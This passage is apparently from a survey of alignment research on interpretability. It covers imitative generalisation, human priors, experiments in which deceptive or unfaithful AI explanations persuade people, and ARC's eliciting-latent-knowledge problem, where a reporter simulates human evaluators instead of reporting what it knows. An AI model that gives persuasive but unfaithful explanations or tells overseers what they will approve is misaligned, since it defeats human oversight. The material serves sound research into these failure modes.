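The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has a much stricter rule, described in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Under this rule, researchers must never assume that a network's unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour they have seen. For example, they can't conclude that a model's average error is low because it was low on 100 random inputs, or that two neurons are correlated because they were correlated on 100 samples. ARC uses the rule as a rough definition of "mechanistic" reasoning and admits that it doesn't have a clear definition.

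The rule forbids some inferences that statisticians would allow. If a network makes no mistakes on 100 random inputs, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that it errs on fewer than about 3% of inputs drawn in the same way. This bound doesn't apply to inputs drawn in a different way, which are the ones that matter for the husky network.

Deliberately varying the data seems more promising. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* discusses an agent that learns to play a game in which the coin is always in the same place. The training data fits both the goal "go to the coin" and the goal "go to the location", so the network's prior alone determines which one the agent learns. Researchers can then find out which it learned by putting the coin in random places. The equivalent for the husky network is to add photographs of huskies on grass and other dogs on snow.

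The training-data test compares readers' answers with each dog's true breed. Readers of A and B who follow the unit with equal confidence will give the same wrong answers on the added photographs, and both will lose 4.61 points per photograph. This loss shows that the unit is a poor guide to breed, but it doesn't show which claim about the unit is true.

The added photographs do help the doubtful reader of A, who gives probabilities of 0.9 where the reader of B gives 0.99. Each original photograph favours B by ln(0.99/0.9), or 0.095, and each added photograph favours A by ln(0.1/0.01), or 2.30, so it takes 42 added photographs to outweigh the original 1,000. But this advantage comes from the reader's doubt, which a false interpretation can also cause. For example, "This unit fires on huskies, but trust it only nine times in ten" would earn the same score as A.

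Varied photographs help the text that only describes dogs even more. If all 200 new photographs count towards the score, B's total is −931.1, worse than the −831.8 from guessing throughout. The reader of the text about dogs scores −12.1. The more varied the photographs are, the more clearly the test favours an accurate guide to dogs, even if it contains no information about the network.

To decide between A and B, someone has to check whether the unit fires on a photograph of a husky standing on grass. This is a different test because it checks answers against the unit's activation instead of the dog's breed. The photograph can be used in both tests, but only the activation is evidence of what the unit detects.

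Barnes's joint search can change the weights as well as the annotations. If varied photographs were added, a snow unit would lead people to wrong labels, so the search would move towards a network with a unit that fires on huskies against any background. The annotation "fires on huskies" would then be true, because the network had changed to match it. This would help someone who wants to label dogs, but not someone who has to interpret an existing network.

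Varying the data also requires someone to think of the coincidence beforehand. If every husky in the old and new photographs wears a harness, "this unit fires on harnesses" will still fit the data after the backgrounds change. The added photographs also need labels, but imitative generalisation is meant to answer questions that nobody has labelled.

### A human prior that takes the wiring into account

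Barnes proposes using the human prior to tell false interpretations that fit the training data from faithful ones. In her annotated version, people judge the network and its annotations together, so the prior reflects whether the annotations fit the network's structure. For example, if people see that a "snow detector" can make a "husky detector" fire without any contribution from ears, tail or fluffy coat, they could reject the husky annotation as implausible, even though it fits the training data.

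This example uses invented numbers. People who read only the text might give B a prior of 0.10 and A a prior of 0.01, because they know the network's task is to recognise huskies and so expect to find a husky detector. People who can also see that ears and coat feed nothing into the unit might give B 0.001 and A 0.10. In both cases, each interpretation has a training-data agreement of −10.05.

| Interpretation | Log prior from the text alone | Total | Log prior with the wiring visible | Total |
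|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "fires on snow" | −4.61 | −14.66 | −2.30 | −12.35 |
| B: "fires on huskies" | −2.30 | −12.35 | −6.91 | −16.96 |

B beats A by 2.30 when people have only the text, but A beats B by 4.61 when they can see the wiring. The photographs and their labels are the same in both cases, so the reversal is due only to the prior.

The judgement is called a "prior" because people make it before they see how well z fits the training data, though they may use anything else they know, including what they learned from examining the weights. Evidence about the network therefore enters the score through this term, but so does mere persuasiveness. If somebody gives B a probability of 0.10, the formula adds −2.30 to its total, whether they traced the connections or liked the sound of the sentence.

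The remedy is also fairly weak against differences in the other term, fit to the training data. It worked in the table because A and B fitted the data equally well. If the reader of A is doubtful and scores −105.4, A loses 95.3 points. The judgement based on the wiring cancels the 2.30 by which B would have led on the text alone, but recovers only 4.61 of those 95.3 points, so B wins by 90.7. To reverse that, people would have to consider B practically impossible. If they gave it a probability of exactly zero, its log prior would be minus infinity and no fit could make up for it, but the same would be true of any correct interpretation they ruled out by mistake.

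The question "how plausible is this network with these annotations?" is also ambiguous. It can mean "do these annotations describe this network correctly?" or "is this a sensible way to recognise a husky?" The probabilities in the table are based on the first meaning. Someone using the second would also give A a low prior, because recognising a husky by snow is a bad method. That low prior would help in Barnes's search by pushing it towards a better network. But in grading interpretations of a fixed network, it would penalise an accurate description of a fault.

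Finally, people can read the wiring only by using other annotations, which may also be false. Suppose the snow unit has been annotated "husky detector" and three lower units feed it. One responds to large white areas, one to soft, grainy textures and one to bluish shadows. Someone could annotate them as "white coat", "fluffy fur" and "blue eyes". A reader who checked whether the "white coat" and "fluffy fur" units contribute to the "husky detector" would find that they do. All four annotations would be false, but they would support one another, and a search for the highest prior would select them over the true ones if people found them more convincing.

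A reader could in principle find the error by tracing the connections down to the pixels, which need no annotation, but the path may run through many layers and thousands of weights. Barnes herself says it is unclear what kind of annotations would let people understand a computation well enough to judge whether it is plausible.

### Whether people can assign good priors

Ngo objected that people are really bad at assigning priors even to fairly simple statements. He thinks this is the main reason we need science.

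Barnes agreed that people are not necessarily good at it. Her main reply was that nobody has anything better than the considered judgement of an "amplified" human, meaning a person helped by AI systems, for example by dividing a question into smaller ones. Such a person could adopt a neural network's built-in prior if they decided it was better than their own, so in theory the human prior should be at least as good as the network's.

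She also disagreed with Ngo about science. She thinks scientists mostly collect data and measure how well theories fit it. They still need a prior, because infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and they choose the simple and elegant ones.

Her first reply shows at most that the human prior is the best one available. That prior could still be bad, and how much this matters depends on how strongly the data favor one interpretation over another. Suppose the data include a photograph for which one interpretation leads readers to give the correct label a probability of 0.99, and the other leads them to give it 0.01. That photograph shifts the balance by 4.60, the natural log of 99, which is about enough to cancel a hundredfold error in the prior. With a few more such photographs, the prior hardly matters.

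When readers of A and B give the same answers on every photograph, nothing cancels the error. Ngo's objection is therefore strongest where Barnes relies most on the prior. A scientist can often design an experiment to distinguish two theories that fit equally well, but a search limited to a fixed set of labelled photographs cannot.

Ngo also worried that a useful z would contain many large claims about the world. He had no idea how to assign a probability to all of them together, even in theory, because different parts of z might interact in complicated ways. Barnes answered that people could have AI help and would only need to judge whether a particular change made z more or less plausible. She wasn't sure how much of an obstacle the problem would be in practice.

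Judging one change at a time can go wrong when the annotations support one another. If the lower units are already labeled "white coat", "fluffy fur" and "blue eyes", then changing the top annotation from "husky" to "snow" makes the set of annotations less plausible, even though the new annotation is true. People would reject the correction unless they considered changing all four annotations at once.

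### A z that nobody can read in full

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, with Shah and Evan Hubinger, examined the problem of size in more detail in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022). *Notes on Learning the Prior*, by Spencer Becker-Kahn, explains their argument and adds examples.

Using a very large z may be manageable, because a person labelling one photograph needs only the passages about similar dogs, and an AI system could find them. Judging the prior is harder because it concerns all of z, and people can consider only a few statements at a time, however well a system summarises z.

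Suppose people read z by questioning a model that can produce any of its statements. The most direct meaning of prior(z) is then the probability that all of those statements are true:

prior(z) = P(E₁ and E₂ and ... and Eₘ)

where Eᵢ is the event that statement i is true. If even one statement is certainly false, the prior is zero. Now suppose there are 1,000 statements and a person is 99% sure of each. If they are independent, the probability that all are true is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004. If they are all different wordings of one claim, it is still 0.99. So a person could check every statement separately and still not know which of these very different numbers was closer to the truth. The answer depends on how the statements are related.

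Irving observed that people form overall judgements of long texts, such as books. He thinks they support these judgements with arguments that use only a few statements at once. This gives some hope that people could work out the probability of a whole text from small groups of statements. For instance, each statement might depend directly on few enough others for a person to consider them together.

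Many generative models turn a point in a space of numbers into a sentence, and nearby points produce similar sentences. His counterexample uses a path between two such points. One produces a sentence describing a husky as large, fluffy and wolf-like, and the other produces "Ripe tomatoes are usually red". The first few sentences along the path might replace "large" with "big", or "looks like a wolf" with "is closely related to wolves". Each sentence is strongly related to its neighbours, but the last one is about tomatoes instead of huskies.

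If the steps are small enough, a statement can be closely related to far more than n others. The relation weakens gradually along the path, so there is no clear place to divide the statements into separate groups. Becker-Kahn notes that there are only finitely many grammatical sentences of a given length, so the steps cannot be infinitely small. But n would have to be small to be useful, and a model could plausibly produce tens or hundreds of related sentences.

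In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman and colleagues had already generated sentences along such paths with a real language model. The sentences between the endpoints were almost always grammatical and often shared topic and vocabulary with their neighbours. But on one path, "i can't do it" came immediately before "i can do it". If z contained both statements without probabilities attached, its prior would be zero, whatever else it contained.

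Irving then considered a weaker hope, that one can calculate the probability of the whole from the probabilities of all groups of n statements. Becker-Kahn showed with a four-sided die that this cannot be literally true. Take n = 2 and these three statements about one roll:

- U: the roll is 1 or 2
- V: the roll is 1 or 3
- W: the roll is 2 or 3

Any two of U, V and W are true together with probability 1/4. For example, U and V are both true only if the roll is 1. But all three can never be true together. Suppose we replace W with "the roll is 1". Each pair is still true together with probability 1/4, but now all three are also true together with probability 1/4, because they are all true when the roll is 1.

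In that example, W has a probability of 1/2 and its replacement only 1/4, so someone who also knew the probability of each single statement could tell the two cases apart. Using "The roll is 1 or 4" as the replacement removes this difference. Every single statement then has a probability of 1/2 and every pair 1/4, as in the original set, but all three are true together with probability 1/4 instead of 0.

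The same thing could happen with annotations. Each one and every pair might seem likely, even though the network's structure prevents them from all being true. In a debate about z, a dishonest system could cite the pairs as evidence for the whole set. Shah concluded that researchers need a way to prevent arguments that rely on the n-statement assumption where it fails. Alternatively, an honest debater might always have a reasonably simple counterargument. Irving wanted to learn how the assumption fails, so that researchers would know what safety margins to add.

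In a comment on Becker-Kahn's notes, Irving doubted that anyone could avoid the problem completely. Some of the information a model learns is statistical, and he did not see how to convey it to people without a simplifying assumption. He thought safety was still possible if the error from that assumption was smaller than the safety margin, or if researchers found a way to make the model use only information that people can interpret.

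### Why z may have to resemble the network

Christiano later took the view that z must reflect the structure of an ordinarily trained network, which makes the difficulty of judging all of z harder to avoid. The network's weights are already a compressed form of what it learned from the training data, and z only has to compete with those weights, so he expected the two to be about the same size. Irving also thought z would probably end up being the weights or a "homomorphic image" of them, meaning a copy that preserves their structure but may be simpler.

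This makes a text that only describes dogs less likely to be selected on hard tasks, since it would leave out too much of what the network has learned. But it also makes faithfulness essential. If z is an annotated version of the network, people will answer new questions by interpreting its parts, and they will make mistakes wherever they misunderstand a part. They have to use the human prior to find the errors that the training data doesn't reveal, and they have to do this for an object as large as the network. At one weight per second, reading a billion weights would take about 32 years.

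Christiano's main reservation was that this seems really hard and may in some sense only restate the original problem. He started with the case of a person who has enough time to study all of z, even if z is as large as the weights. He expected a solution to that case to extend easily to people with limited time. Irving's examples are a reason to doubt that expectation, because a person who sees only a few statements at a time may lack the information needed to judge the whole.

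In an AXRP interview quoted in *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Barnes said that she and her colleagues had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work, though the proposal seemed like the right sort of direction. Becker-Kahn was unsure whether to continue with the theory of priors or to work directly on finding out what a trained network's weights compute.

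## When people accept explanations that misdescribe the model

Imitative generalisation relies on the human prior to separate true interpretations from false ones that fit the data equally well. This works only if people find the true ones more convincing. To test whether they do, an experimenter has to know what the model computes, which is easiest if they build the model to perform a computation they have chosen.

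### A classifier that used race

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) used readable if-then rules to build a classifier that predicted whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. They hid the rules from most of their participants. The data covered about 32,000 defendants in US state courts, with 37 features for each.

The participants were 47 law students. Lakkaraju and Bastani call them domain experts, though only 16 claimed in-depth knowledge of bail decisions and the others claimed at least some familiarity. The students first marked which features a classifier should use and which it should leave out. Their top choices to leave out were race and gender, and their top choices to use were earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then made a classifier that used race and gender and ignored the other two. It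 was right on 83.3% of test cases.

They also generated three explanations of this classifier, each a set of if-then rules. All three gave nearly the same outputs as the classifier but mentioned different features. In the main test, 41 of the students each saw either the classifier's own rules or one of the explanations, chosen at random. The students then said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

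| What the students saw | Agreement with the classifier's outputs | Share who would trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the two features students wanted | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with only the two features students wanted | 98.2% | 88% |

The paper's headline figure, that students were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier, compares the last row with the first. With about ten people in each group, it probably comes from comparing 8 out of 9 students with 1 out of 11. The gap between 70% and 88% could therefore be due to one person, but the jump from 10% to 70% is hard to attribute to chance.

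The reasons the students gave show that they mainly looked for race and gender, which was sensible. The second set of rules also misdescribed the classifier by including two features the classifier didn't use, but students still reached the right verdict because the rules included race and gender too. Their method failed only when the explanation left out race and gender. The researchers had warned everyone that the explanations were correlational and not causal, but readers can't learn from such a warning which features are missing.

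An explanation can closely match a classifier's outputs and still be wrong about how the classifier works. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with two features, x₁ and x₂, that always have the same value. The classifier outputs 1 when x₂ is at least 0, but according to the explanation, it does so when x₁ is at least 0. The explanation matches the classifier on every case in the data but has the wrong feature. The husky network has the same problem, since it relies on snow but is explained as relying on huskies.

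Real features are rarely perfect copies of one another, so they also prove a more general bound. An explanation that leaves out the forbidden features can disagree with the classifier on as little as

L + 2ε_R + ε_A

of cases, or less. L is how often the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the classifier. ε_R is how often the closest substitute classifier that avoids the forbidden features disagrees with the original. ε_A is the extra disagreement when an explanation of the substitute has to avoid those features too. If each quantity is 1%, somebody can write a readable explanation that never mentions race and still matches the classifier on at least 96% of cases. All this takes is other features, such as a zip code, from which one can work out race fairly well.

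The remaining six students could ask for further explanations, such as how the classifier treats defendants of different races, whereas the other 41 had to judge a finished text. Only one of the six trusted the classifier, though six people are too few to prove much.

### Reasons for wrong answers

A larger experiment measured how much an explanation adds to the effect of a wrong verdict. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports 11,780 ratings of news headlines from 589 people. Participants rated each of 20 headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw a verdict from an AI system and could then revise their rating. One group saw only the verdict, while another also saw an explanation, which the researchers generated by having the language model GPT-3 complete "This is true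 because..." or "This is false because...". For deceptive explanations, they gave GPT-3 the wrong opening.

A wrong verdict by itself raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. The researchers had preregistered their analysis, publishing the plan in advance.

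They also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. This comparison was not preregistered. The limits of the rating scale may also explain the difference, since someone who already rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point but down by three.

Participants who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines somewhat more after a deceptive explanation. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the stated reasons would not have supported the verdict, even if true, than when the logic was valid. The difference was not significant for true headlines.

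These explanations were about the world. The researchers chose the verdict first, so even an honest explanation did not describe how GPT-3 reached a verdict, and the experiment can't show whether people recognise a true account of a model. The finding that stated reasons make a wrong verdict more convincing does carry over to interpretations of networks. Noticing bad logic probably protects people less there. Readers can check from the text alone whether reasons support a conclusion, but a claim like "this unit fires on huskies" can be false without containing any bad logic. People also know far more about the news than about activations, so there is little reason to expect them to judge interpretations of networks any better.

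Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used questions that participants could follow but mostly couldn't solve. They showed 125 high school graduates eight problems each from a hard entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Every problem came with an answer from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out reasoning text before it answers. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment of whether an answer was right. Five groups of 25 saw different material alongside the answers. The acceptance rates below follow from the paper's reported recall and accuracy.

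| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's reasoning text | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning text | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer, written afterwards | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and arguments written afterwards are "persuasive but not informative". The table supports a weaker conclusion, because reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of 2 or even 5 points could easily be chance. Still, people who saw the reasoning text accepted more than half of the wrong answers. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted wrong answers least often, though that improvement is also small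 for groups of this size.

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) found larger effects when answers were wrong. In its scenario, an attacker cannot change a system's wrong answer but can choose how a language model words the explanation. More than 200 participants reported nearly the same trust in these explanations as in ordinary explanations of correct answers. The most effective ones imitated expert writing, with citations or statistics in a neutral tone. Participants were most vulnerable on harder tasks and in fields such as medicine and business, and less so in mathematics and law.

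How often people accept wrong answers also depends on the form of the explanation and on who reads it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, found that written reasoning made people rely more on wrong AI suggestions, while highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect. Overall, tutors relied on wrong suggestions less than people recruited online did, but the two groups did not differ significantly when they saw only written reasoning. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), when a wrong suggestion contradicted people's first choice and came with a text explanation, those without experience of AI switched to it 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those with experience. The experienced group switched more often, 59.0% of the time, when the explanation was a bar chart. A result for one format or one kind of reader may therefore not hold for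 another.

These experiments all varied whether the answer was right, not whether the explanation was faithful. The closest to a direct test is an experiment by Sharma and colleagues. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, people who saw one response at a time rated responses with unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible rationale shows only that a model can generate rationales, and that finding the source of a decision takes different evidence. The paper points out that people have the same weakness, since participants in psychology experiments have given convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly switched.

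### Misreading what caused what

A model produces reasoning text on the way to its answer, and each sentence can affect what comes next, so this text may seem a safer guide than an argument written afterwards. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier sentences affect a later one. They used reasoning texts by DeepSeek R1 and Qwen-3 on 15 school mathematics problems. They deleted one sentence at a time from the text before a target sentence and had the model write the target again, with randomness switched off. If the target's meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause.

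They then gave 50 multiple-choice questions to 80 people, nearly all of whom had university degrees. Each question showed a target sentence and four earlier ones, and participants had to choose the one whose deletion had changed the target. As a hint, they could also see the start of the changed version. Participants averaged 29% correct, compared with 25% for random guessing, and nobody reached 50%. People who took longer over a question did no better. Accuracy differed considerably between models, at 38% on texts by DeepSeek R1 and 21% on texts by Qwen-3.

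One of the questions suggests why the task was so hard. In a problem about a runner, the target sentence stated that each sprint is 60 metres. Many readers would choose an earlier sentence that had already mentioned the distance, but the one that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The problem itself also gave the distance, so the model could still find it there when the sentence mentioning it was missing.

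The test used by Levy and colleagues picks out sentences that nothing else in the text can replace, and some of these may affect what the model writes next without affecting how it solves the problem. A reader who looks for where a number came from is answering a slightly different question. But anyone who reads a reasoning text and says "it concluded this because of that" is making the kind of claim the study tested, and people's accuracy on such claims was barely better than chance.

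An explanation can also mislead when everything it states is true. Jacovi and Goldberg show this in their later paper with systems made of two networks. The first, a selector, picks words from a text, and the second, a predictor, classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers usually accept the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably had no other input.

In their invented example, a reviewer calls a movie about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The system must classify the review as positive or negative. Suppose that in its training data the word "Iran" goes with negative reviews even more strongly than "disappointed" does, and that the selector has learned to highlight words a human annotator would choose. The selector could then use "Iran" to settle on "negative" and pass only "disappointed" to the predictor,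 which outputs "negative". Because the predictor saw only "disappointed", a reader will conclude that this word decided the classification, but the output would have been "positive" if the film had been about Hawaii.

The selector might pass on its decision through the pattern of the highlighting, for example by choosing words near the beginning for one class and near the end for another. To test whether this is possible in real systems, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to predict a system's decision from only the positions of the highlighted words. On news articles in four categories, it was right 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On film reviews in two categories, it was right 54% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The positions therefore carry some information about the decision, and the usual definition of a faithful highlight allows a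 predictor to use it. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that these results don't prove the predictors did so.

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the problem to readers supplying their own causal story. Someone who sees a highlight may take it for a summary the system made before deciding, or for evidence it gathered afterwards. They call this social attribution, because people work out one another's intentions in the same way. They want designers to decide which story readers will tell themselves and then build the system so that the story is true.

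Jacovi and Goldberg propose a system in which the predictor first classifies the whole text. The selector then searches for words that lead the same predictor to the same decision when it is given nothing else. A reader can correctly take those words as evidence for the decision but still be wrong to take them as the reason for it. In the film review, "disappointed" might pass this test because it is enough to produce "negative" by itself, even if "Iran" determined the decision when the predictor was given the whole text. They accept that the selected words do not include all the evidence.

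Heat-maps of the husky network could mislead readers in the same way. A map might mark the area around the dog's paws and be entirely accurate about which pixels affect the output. Most readers would still think the network is responding to the paws, when it is responding to the snow between them.

### Persuasiveness as a metric

Despite these problems, researchers often score explanations by how convincing they are. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers that introduced new explainable AI (XAI) methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers that evaluated their method quantitatively, 68 used plausibility, the most common criterion. To measure it, researchers usually had people mark the important part of an image or text and calculated how well the explanation overlapped with it, rather than asking anyone whether the explanation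 was convincing.

The main objection is that such a score uses the wrong answer key, which is close to Jacovi and Goldberg's earlier objection to answers supplied by people. If a model relies on the snow in husky photographs, an annotator who outlines the dog in every photograph would give a low score to an accurate heat-map.

A second objection is that if researchers keep the model fixed and look for a method with more plausible explanations, the model makes as many mistakes as before, but more of them come with a convincing explanation. The paper assumes that explanations are already reasonably faithful and calls an explanation misleading if it is plausible but the prediction is wrong. It compared 16 heat-map methods on models that grade brain tumours from scans, and methods with higher average plausibility also had a higher share of misleading explanations. This is weaker evidence than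 it sounds, because a correlation is almost guaranteed when high plausibility is part of the definition of "misleading". The methods also differed in faithfulness, as the paper notes.

People seem more likely to accept a model's prediction when they find its explanation plausible. In one experiment, 35 neurosurgeons each graded tumours on 25 scans, saw a model's prediction with a heat-map, made a final decision and rated how well the heat-map fitted their own clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 out of 10 when the doctor's final decision agreed with the model and 3.82 when it did not. The paper presents this as evidence that plausible heat-maps lead doctors to accept predictions. The influence could also run the other way, since a doctor who has already reached the same diagnosis as the model will probably find its heat-map more sensible. A further analysis still found an effect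 of plausibility after adjusting for how easy each scan was, but that adjustment would not rule out this reverse influence.

The third objection is mathematical. If the plausibility of an explanation is unrelated to whether the prediction is right, a person who relies on it to decide when to accept the model's answers cannot do better than both the model and the person alone. Suppose a doctor and a model are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. If the doctor accepts right and wrong predictions equally often and otherwise judges alone, the pair will also be right 80% of the time. If the doctor accepts 90% of the right predictions and only 40% of the wrong ones, the figure rises to

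0.8 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88

The first term covers right predictions that the doctor accepts. The other two cover right and wrong predictions that the doctor rejects before diagnosing correctly alone. The gain comes entirely from accepting wrong predictions less often than right ones.

The paper therefore recommends checking whether plausibility correlates with correctness. If the correlation is strong, a method's implausible explanations can warn users of likely errors. An earlier study had found a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 for the 16 methods on brain scans.

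Jacovi and Goldberg object on ethical grounds to systems designed to give plausible explanations. A user wants to understand how the model reached a decision, but such a system is designed to convince the user that the decision is right. When the decision is wrong, they liken the difference between these two goals to the difference between an innocent mistake and a lie. In their view, users who understand what the model did can judge for themselves whether it was sensible.

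The best argument for plausibility is that people have to understand an explanation before they can use it, and familiar reasons are easier to understand. If a heat-map marks a bee's body, anyone can see why the model answered "bee". If it marks a patch of background, people may not understand why. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* agrees that plausible features help but denies that they are necessary. Its counterexample is a heat-map that marks the flowers around a bee, with a caption describing them. Readers immediately understand that the model relied on the flowers, even though they think this is a bad way to recognise a bee. The argument therefore supports requiring explanations to be intelligible, which the list of 4,608 weights is not, but it doesn't support rating explanations higher because people agree with them.

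Plausibility can also be a sign of a better model. If researchers keep the explanation method fixed and train the model until its heat-maps look more like human ones, the model may have learned to use the features that people use. That would improve the model, but not the method that produced the heat-maps.

### What happens when approval selects explanations

People's judgements can be useful even if they accept many unfaithful explanations. Suppose a method produces 100 candidate explanations, 10 of them faithful, and judges accept 80% of the faithful ones and 30% of the others. They would accept 8 faithful explanations and 27 unfaithful ones, so 23% of the accepted explanations would be faithful. Someone who trusted every accepted explanation would usually be wrong, but would still do better than by picking candidates at random, of which 10% would be faithful.

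Now suppose engineers train the method to produce explanations that judges approve of. The easiest way to earn approval may be to make unfaithful explanations sound better. If judges come to accept 80% of those too, the numbers change as follows.

| | Faithful, accepted (of 10) | Unfaithful, accepted (of 90) | Faithful share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 27 | 8 of 35 (23%) |
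| After training | 8 | 72 | 8 of 80 (10%) |

The share of accepted explanations that are faithful is back at 10%, the same as before judging, so acceptance is no longer evidence of faithfulness. It used to multiply the odds that an explanation was faithful by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and now it multiplies them by 1. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive the judges. To the engineers, the training even looks like a success, because judges now accept 80 explanations instead of 35.

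If judges accepted 90% of the unfaithful explanations, only 8 of the 89 accepted explanations would be faithful, and approval would be slight evidence that an explanation was unfaithful. This is possible in principle, because a method that can ignore what the model computes can produce whatever readers find most convincing, while a faithful explanation has to report what the model used, such as the snow.

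More judges would help only before training. Suppose three judges make their mistakes independently and an explanation passes only if all three accept it. Before training, about 5.1 of the 10 faithful explanations would pass (10 × 0.8³) and about 2.4 of the 90 unfaithful ones (90 × 0.3³), so 68% of those that passed would be faithful. After training, each judge accepts both kinds equally often, so only 10% of those that passed would be faithful again, however many judges there are.

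Even before training, 68% is optimistic, because people tend to make the same mistakes. On half of the questions that Levy and colleagues asked, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, far more agreement than chance would produce. The most popular answer was right on only 40% of those questions. If all three judges accept exactly the same explanations, the second and third leave the share at 23%.

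## Questions that people cannot check

In the experiments on wrong AI answers, the researchers knew which answers were wrong and could count how often people accepted them. For some questions, nobody knows the correct answer. Labels for these questions record only what people believe, so a claim that agrees with every label may contain the same mistakes. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from ARC, studies this case. The title phrase, shortened to ELK, means getting a model to report what it has inferred about things its users can't see.

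### The vault and the reporter

One example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its main part is a network that receives the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches many sequences for one whose predicted footage people would rate highly. Most of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge the sequences by the predicted footage. Some sequences might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine.

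The predictor can forecast such footage only if its activations reflect the tampering. To extract this information, Christiano and colleagues add a second output to the network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Each answer is in effect an interpretation of the predictor, and it is faithful if it matches what the activations imply about the diamond.

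The obvious way to train the reporter is on questions that people can answer confidently. For example, a weak AI could operate the vault, so any tampering would be crude enough for people to spot. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that the reporter would then answer harder questions honestly, since the predictor has already computed what happened and the reporter only has to put it into words. But they describe two reporters that would do equally well in training.

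"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" supposes that the predictor and people each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into people's variables. If the predictor records what is at each position in space, the translator finds the position of the diamond and reports whether it is on the pedestal. The human simulator uses only the actions and the footage, including the predicted part, to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

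The table gives both reporters' answers to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" in four invented scenes.

| Scene | Can people check it? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber carries the diamond out in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A robber hangs a crooked photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, then takes the diamond | Yes | No | No |
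| A robber puts up a perfect screen between two camera frames, then takes the diamond | No | No | Yes |

People would wrongly answer "yes" about the last scene. A careful researcher would leave it out of the training data, and a careless one would include it with the wrong label.

### Why the labels do not select the faithful reporter

1. People can label a question reliably only if they can tell what happened, so reliable training data contain only checkable questions.
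2. On those questions, the predictor's information and people's beliefs lead to the same answer.
3. The direct translator and the human simulator therefore get the same score.
4. The two reporters disagree when the tampering is good enough to fool people.
5. Something other than the score must decide which reporter the training produces. It might be simplicity, and the human simulator may be the simpler of the two.

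The husky network had a similar problem, but anyone could photograph a husky on grass and check whether the unit fires. Researchers can also read all the predictor's activations, but they need the reporter to find out which ones represent the diamond.

The claim about simplicity is the least certain step. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, but that model stays the same size however large the predictor becomes. The direct translator seems simpler at first because it only has to locate each human concept in the predictor, but the translation may grow with the predictor. If the predictor represents the world as physical fields, the translator has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules and solid objects, before it can identify a diamond. Even if the direct translator turned out to be simpler, training would not have selected it because of the labels.

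Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose people mislabel ten questions in a way that a model can learn to predict, and both reporters give their own answers a probability of 0.99. The human simulator reproduces the mistakes and has almost no log loss on these questions, while the direct translator answers correctly and has a log loss of about 46 nats. The ten mistakes therefore give a Bayes factor of about 10^20 in favour of the human simulator.

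Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove formal versions of both results. Their example is a model that learns from an engineer's labels whether pieces of code are correct. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned to predict either correctness or the engineer's verdict, and these will differ on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. They call a model that predicts the verdict an "evaluation simulator".

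The theorems concern "robustly capable" models, which do as well as possible on their objective however circumstances change. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every model that is robustly capable at earning the evaluator's approval is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, provided the training method does not favor some models that are robustly capable on the training data over others.

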